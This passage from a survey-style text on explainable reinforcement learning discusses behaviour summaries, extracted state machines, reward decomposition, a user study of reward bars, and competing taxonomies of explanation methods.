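If the robot turns away from a customer's door because its battery is low, its owner can see that it will charge and then come back. The owner can also calculate that the robot charges once for every four deliveries on average (0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25), which an explanation of a single turn would not show. Grouping the states hides details, such as which way the robot goes around an obstacle. Milani and colleagues add that the method requires yes-or-no features.

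### Summaries of behaviour

The simplest way to learn about an agent is to watch it, but nobody has time to watch thousands of runs. HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, selects short clips. It looks for states where the choice of action matters most, and measures this by

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

For an agent that always takes the best action, this is the same as the weight VIPER uses to choose training examples for its tree.

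Choosing states by importance alone might fill the summary with ten clips of the same dangerous crossing. To avoid this, HIGHLIGHTS compares each important state it finds with the most similar state already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two. Each clip shows the chosen state and the steps around it.

The clips show what the agent actually did, but they may mislead viewers about the rest of its behaviour. Milani and colleagues point out that such measures favour extreme moments, when a bad action would have serious consequences, and do not show how the moments fit together. In a complicated environment, the clips may be too far apart in time to be of much use. The selection also relies on the agent's own Q-values, so if these badly underestimate a danger, the summary may omit the moment an inspector most needs to see.

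*Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2020) describes a user study of highlight videos of agents playing Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road. No method of choosing clips suited every agent and situation. Showing every aspect of an agent's behaviour could confuse viewers, because its best and worst performances appeared one after the other.

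Viewers can also choose the clips themselves. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called ASQ-IT, which searches recorded runs for scenes that match a request. On a simulated highway, for example, a user can ask for scenes in which the agent starts behind another car in lane 1 and ends in lane 4.

A summary of this kind is post-hoc, but it uses no second model or feature scores. A clip covers more than one output but much less than the whole policy, so the summary is neither local nor global in the usual sense.

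### Agents with a memory

The bank's model always gives the same output for the same input. But many agents use a recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next, so the same observation can lead to different actions. For example, a guard robot might reach the same junction on every round and alternate between the left and right corridors. The camera image is identical each time, so scoring its pixels cannot explain why the robot went left on a particular round.

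Koul and colleagues (2019) convert such a network into a finite-state machine, which has a limited number of memory states. For each memory state and observation, a table gives the action and the next memory state. The guard robot needs only two:

| Memory | Observation | Action | Next memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Corridor | Go forward | A |
| A | Junction | Turn left | B |
| B | Corridor | Go forward | B |
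| B | Junction | Turn right | A |

A reader can work out that B means "I went left last time". The original network might spread the same information over hundreds of numbers.

The conversion compresses the network's memory and then merges states to make the machine as small as possible. Milani and colleagues warn that this can merge states that mean different things to people. For example, a car may behave the same way when waiting for a pedestrian as when waiting for a green light, so the smallest machine may need only one state for both. Danesh and colleagues (2021) proposed a different reduction that preserves the policy's key decision points.

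Milani and colleagues also object that researchers treat the machine as equivalent to the original agent, although the conversion has changed it. The agent acts as if it followed the machine, but computes its actions differently. As with VIPER's tree, this difference matters while the network controls the agent, but not once the machine has replaced the network.

Defenders of the division can reply that the term "post-hoc" is not limited to single outputs. Highlight clips and extracted state machines are both post-hoc, because researchers make them from an already trained policy. A policy trained as a small state machine from the beginning would be intrinsically interpretable. This reply defends the labels well, but it does not defend the usual tests, such as fidelity on single outputs, which cannot measure whether a summary helps someone predict a whole run.

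### A readable rule in different mazes

A robot in a grid maze might follow the policy of going forward if the square ahead is free and turning right otherwise. This policy is as simulatable as a policy can be, since anyone can predict the robot's next move, but whether the robot reaches its goal depends on the maze.

| Maze | Result |
|---|---|
| Empty room of 5 × 5 squares, goal in the centre | The robot circles along the walls for ever |
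| The same room with one box against the left wall, in the second row from the top | The robot reaches the goal in five steps |
| Narrow corridor with a bend to the right | The robot gets through |
| Narrow corridor with a bend to the left | The robot turns back at the bend every time |

In both rooms, the robot starts in the bottom left corner, facing up. Without the box, it follows the walls and never enters the middle. With the box, it moves up two squares, turns right, and moves two squares to the centre. At a bend to the left, the robot turns right twice because it finds a wall ahead each time, and ends up facing the way it came.

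The rule is the same in all four cases, so the differences between them come from the maze. The bank's situation is simpler because refusing one applicant does not change the next applicant's income. Someone with the tree and the list of applicants can work out each output separately. The robot's action determines which square it reaches next, so a reader has to follow the rule and the maze together, step by step. If a neural network supplied the map, the reader could not do this, even though the policy is one sentence long.

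A readable policy is still valuable because it makes behaviour much easier to work out, provided that the environment is also known. A reader of the robot's rule can tell within a few minutes that the robot will never get round a left bend, which would be very hard to discover from a network's weights. The proof that the repaired Pong tree never loses combined the tree with a description of how the ball and paddle move.

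### Splitting the reward before training

Reward decomposition explains an agent's choice by the kinds of reward that the agent expects. Before training starts, the designer divides the reward into components with a meaning, such as reaching the goal and taking damage. The agent learns a separate Q-value $Q_c$ for each component $c$ and chooses the action with the highest total:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

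Suppose the agent can go left or right.

| Action | Goal | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | +6 | −1 | 5 |
| Right | +9 | −6 | 3 |
| Left minus right | −3 | +5 | +2 |

An ordinary agent would have learned only the totals, 5 and 3. The components show that going left is worse for reaching the goal but has the higher total because it avoids damage. Erwig and colleagues (2018) used decomposition to explain agents, whereas earlier researchers had used it to speed up learning. Juozapaitis and colleagues (2019) call the last row a reward difference explanation. For decisions with many components, they pick out a small set of reasons sufficient to justify the choice. If going left also saved one point of fuel, the explanation could omit this, since the five points for damage already outweigh the three lost on the goal.

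The components add up because a Q-value is an expected sum of rewards, so splitting each reward into parts splits the sum the same way. This works only if every component is calculated for the same future actions. If each were calculated for the action that maximizes it, the goal component would be 9, from going right, and the damage component would be −1, from going left. Their sum would be 8, although neither action is worth more than 5.

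The table is also of limited use for predicting what would happen under a different reward. If damage counted half as much, left would be worth 5.5 and right 6, so right would have the higher value. But these figures assume that the agent keeps its present policy after this one choice. An agent trained on the new reward might act differently later, which could change all four components.

Reward decomposition looks largely intrinsic by the three questions about constraint, computation and timing. The designer imposes a structure that people can understand, the components determine the action, and they are named before training. But a neural network usually computes each component, so people can follow how the components are added up but not how the network arrives at a value such as −6 for damage.

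Surveys classify reward decomposition in opposite ways. Heuillet and colleagues list it among transparent algorithms, because the agent learns the explanation together with the policy. Puiutta and Veith list it as post-hoc. They also call it global, whereas *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) calls it local. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) lists it under transparent models, but that category also includes surrogate models, which most writers regard as the standard post-hoc method.

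A variant is even harder to classify because the agent learns how to split the reward during training, but people have to interpret the components afterwards. The components have no names. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used saliency maps to interpret two of them in Seaquest, a game about a submarine. One responded mainly to refilling oxygen and the other to shooting sharks.

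An analyst could also run a finished policy, record the goal and damage rewards separately, and estimate the components from the records. That would be a post-hoc explanation of what the policy earns, but it would not recover the numbers the agent used to choose its actions, and those numbers may be wrong.

Concept bottlenecks and Steerling-8B also combine readable and unreadable steps, so the difficulty is not limited to agents. Someone who defends the division can treat reward decomposition the same way, by saying which part is readable. The words "intrinsic" and "post-hoc" alone do not identify the readable part, so competent surveyors can choose either label for the same method.

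### A user study of reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested whether reward decomposition helps people understand an agent. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent must attack an object in one of four areas of a map. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its allies are harmed. The agent learned six reward components, each with a separate network.

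The 124 participants were not computer science students and had never taken an AI course. One group saw only the game and the score. Another also saw saliency maps, a third also saw bars showing the expected rewards of each action, and a fourth saw both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw its action and their group's explanation, if it had one. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions for accuracy.

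People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than people who saw no explanation. Neither kind of explanation alone produced a significant improvement. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who saw reward bars did significantly better than people who did not, while the advantage from saliency maps could more easily have been due to chance.

Reward bars and saliency maps drew people's attention to different things. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaves differently when it is about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps. Some of the benefit from reward bars may be due to how people's answers were scored, since those who had just spent two hours looking at bars of expected points were likely to mention points.

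The reward bars often showed large expected penalties for harming allies, even when the action was an attack on an enemy, although the trained agent appeared never to attack an ally if it had another option. Anderson and colleagues traced the penalties to training, when the agent sometimes acted at random to explore and its learning algorithm included the harm from future random attacks in its estimates. Exploration had stopped by the time people watched the agent, but the Q-values still contained the penalties. Only eight participants noticed the problem, and all of them had seen reward bars.

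A saliency map could not have shown this mistake directly, because it marks the parts of the screen that influenced the agent, and the mistake was in the rewards the agent expected. A readable copy of the policy would not have shown it either, since the actions looked reasonable. Estimating the components from the finished agent's behaviour would also have missed it, because the random attacks no longer happened. Anderson and colleagues found the fault because they could see the agent's own estimates, and they could explain it because they knew how training had produced those estimates.

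The explanations were much less useful for predicting actions. Accuracy varied from one decision to the next and did not improve with practice, and no group predicted best at every decision. At three of the decisions, participants who saw both explanations predicted worst and those who saw neither predicted best. One participant with both explanations complained of being confused about the main factor, while another with neither correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

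This resembles the experiments on apartment prices, where too much information seemed to make people overlook the model's mistakes. But the game was simple, and 97 of the participants had at least ten hours' experience with similar games. The results may therefore not apply to other people or to agents with thousands of possible actions.

### Grouping methods by what they explain

Milani and colleagues propose grouping methods by which aspect of the agent they explain. In the journal version of their survey, they say they did this because the field lacked a way to organise its papers around sequential decisions. Their second group refers to the Markov decision process, which formally describes a problem by its states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states.

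| Group | What it explains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Which features of the current state led to an action | Readable trees, VIPER, saliency maps |
| Learning process and decision problem | How training, the reward or the environment led to the behaviour | Reward decomposition, influential training experiences |
| Policy level | What the agent does over a long period | HIGHLIGHTS, state machines, graphs of abstract states |

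An engineer with a question about an agent can use this table to find a suitable method. The grouping also shows what researchers have neglected. Milani and colleagues call for more work on rewards, on the agent's effects on its environment and on long-term behaviour.

The taxonomy's first group still separates intrinsic from post-hoc methods. Its subgroups cover learning a readable policy, converting an unreadable policy into a readable one, and explaining actions without converting the policy. Without these subgroups, a decision tree that controls the agent would be classed with a saliency map that may mislead, although users should rely on the tree much more.

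The survey also found that only 12 of its 49 papers included user studies. Some of those studies asked whether people believed the explanations were useful, which doesn't test whether they were. In the other 37, any claim that an explanation helps people is based on other evidence or on the researchers' judgement.

Later surveys have not settled on this grouping. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning (XRL)* (2024) reviews ten earlier surveys and 189 studies, then proposes a new taxonomy. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) groups methods by whether they explain features, states, datasets or models.

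Another work called *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers and classifies each method by what it explains and how. A method can explain a whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action. The division between intrinsic and post-hoc belongs to the "how", so a survey can keep it without classifying methods by it alone. Saulières also applies the two terms to the environment. A decision problem designed to be understandable to people is intrinsic, and converting an obscure one into a readable form is post-hoc. The terms would then cover the map in the maze example as well as the robot's rule.

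Rachum and colleagues think that even these targets omit something that needs explaining, a pattern that recurs across many runs. They imagine a music service that plays "The Final Countdown" in response to 10 percent of requests. Any single choice of that song may be reasonable, leaving nothing to explain, and explaining the entire policy would bring in millions of other songs.

A behaviour can be defined by a function $m$ that takes a policy and returns a number that is higher the more strongly the policy shows the behaviour. For example, an engineer could collect four recorded situations in which a car is close behind a cyclist and look up the probability that the policy accelerates in each. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, their average is $m(\pi) = 0.6$. The question "Why does the car drive aggressively near cyclists?" then becomes "Why is $m(\pi)$ high?", and an analyst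 can look for training experiences that raised it.

The number depends on which situations the engineer collects, and four would be far too few in practice. Rachum and colleagues suggest how three existing methods could be adapted to answer the question, but they have not built such a method.

Their pooled count of papers from three surveys supports the complaint that research has concentrated on a few targets. It lists 192 papers on explaining policies and 105 on explaining actions, but only 17 on learning, 11 on single trajectories and 3 on the agent's objectives.

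The new groupings have boundary problems of their own. Milani and colleagues put a small decision tree under the explanation of actions, while Saulières puts it under the explanation of policies, because the readable policy is the main result and reasons for single actions follow from it. Reward decomposition moves around as well:

| Survey or paper | Where it places reward decomposition |
|---|---|
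| Heuillet and colleagues | Transparent algorithms |
| Puiutta and Veith | Post-hoc |
| Milani and colleagues | Learning process and decision problem |
| Saulières | Explanation of an action |
| Rachum and colleagues | Explanation of an action |

The disagreement in the last three rows is easy to resolve using the distinction Rachum and colleagues draw between the target of an explanation, which is what gets explained, and its source, which is the information used to explain it. In the example of left and right, the target is the choice of left and the source is the reward. Milani and colleagues classify the method by its source, while the other two classify it by its target. The disagreement in the first two rows is about how the explanation relates to the agent's computation, and knowing the target and source does not resolve it.

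### The case for keeping the old division

Many researchers still use the old terms for agents. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) describes intrinsic and post-hoc as a commonly used taxonomy. In *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) want intrinsically interpretable agents to have their own research community, and they founded a workshop for it. The questions they pose include what advantages readable policies have over neural networks and how to measure interpretability without user studies. These questions make sense only if readable policies are a separate subject.

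One practical argument for the division is that an engineer must decide before training whether to restrict the policy or split the reward, but can make highlight clips once the agent is trained. Milani and colleagues themselves use this difference when they compare their three groups, and note that explanations based on the reward or the learning process generally cannot be produced after training.

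The old terms are also useful for comparing which approach researchers favour. Puiutta and Veith found in 2020 that most methods simplified and imitated a complex model instead of using one that was simple by design. Among the works on readable policies that Saulières lists, there are 54 that learn such a policy directly and 34 that learn a surrogate. The two results are not strictly comparable, since the 54 include 20 works on policies with several levels, and only 12 of those 20 focus on interpretability. Grouping by target alone would put all 88 works in one category.

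The strongest reason for keeping the division is that we cannot judge how far to trust an explanation from its target. One example is TREX, Rajapakse and colleagues' method for explaining agents that have to balance two objectives, such as a running robot that should be fast but save energy. It cuts recorded runs into 20-step segments and groups similar ones, so that long leaps might form one group and short strides another. It then trains one new policy on all the segments and several more, each with one group left out. If leaving out the leaps makes the robot slower but saves energy, the leaps probably matter for the balance between speed and energy use.

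TREX's target is patterns within trajectories, so it gives long-term explanations that feature scores cannot. But the experiment compares new policies trained to imitate the expert, and the expert itself never changes. A reader who knows that the method is post-hoc and uses a surrogate will ask how closely the imitation matches the original in total rewards and movement. That question would be pointless for a small tree that controls the robot, because the tree is the policy.
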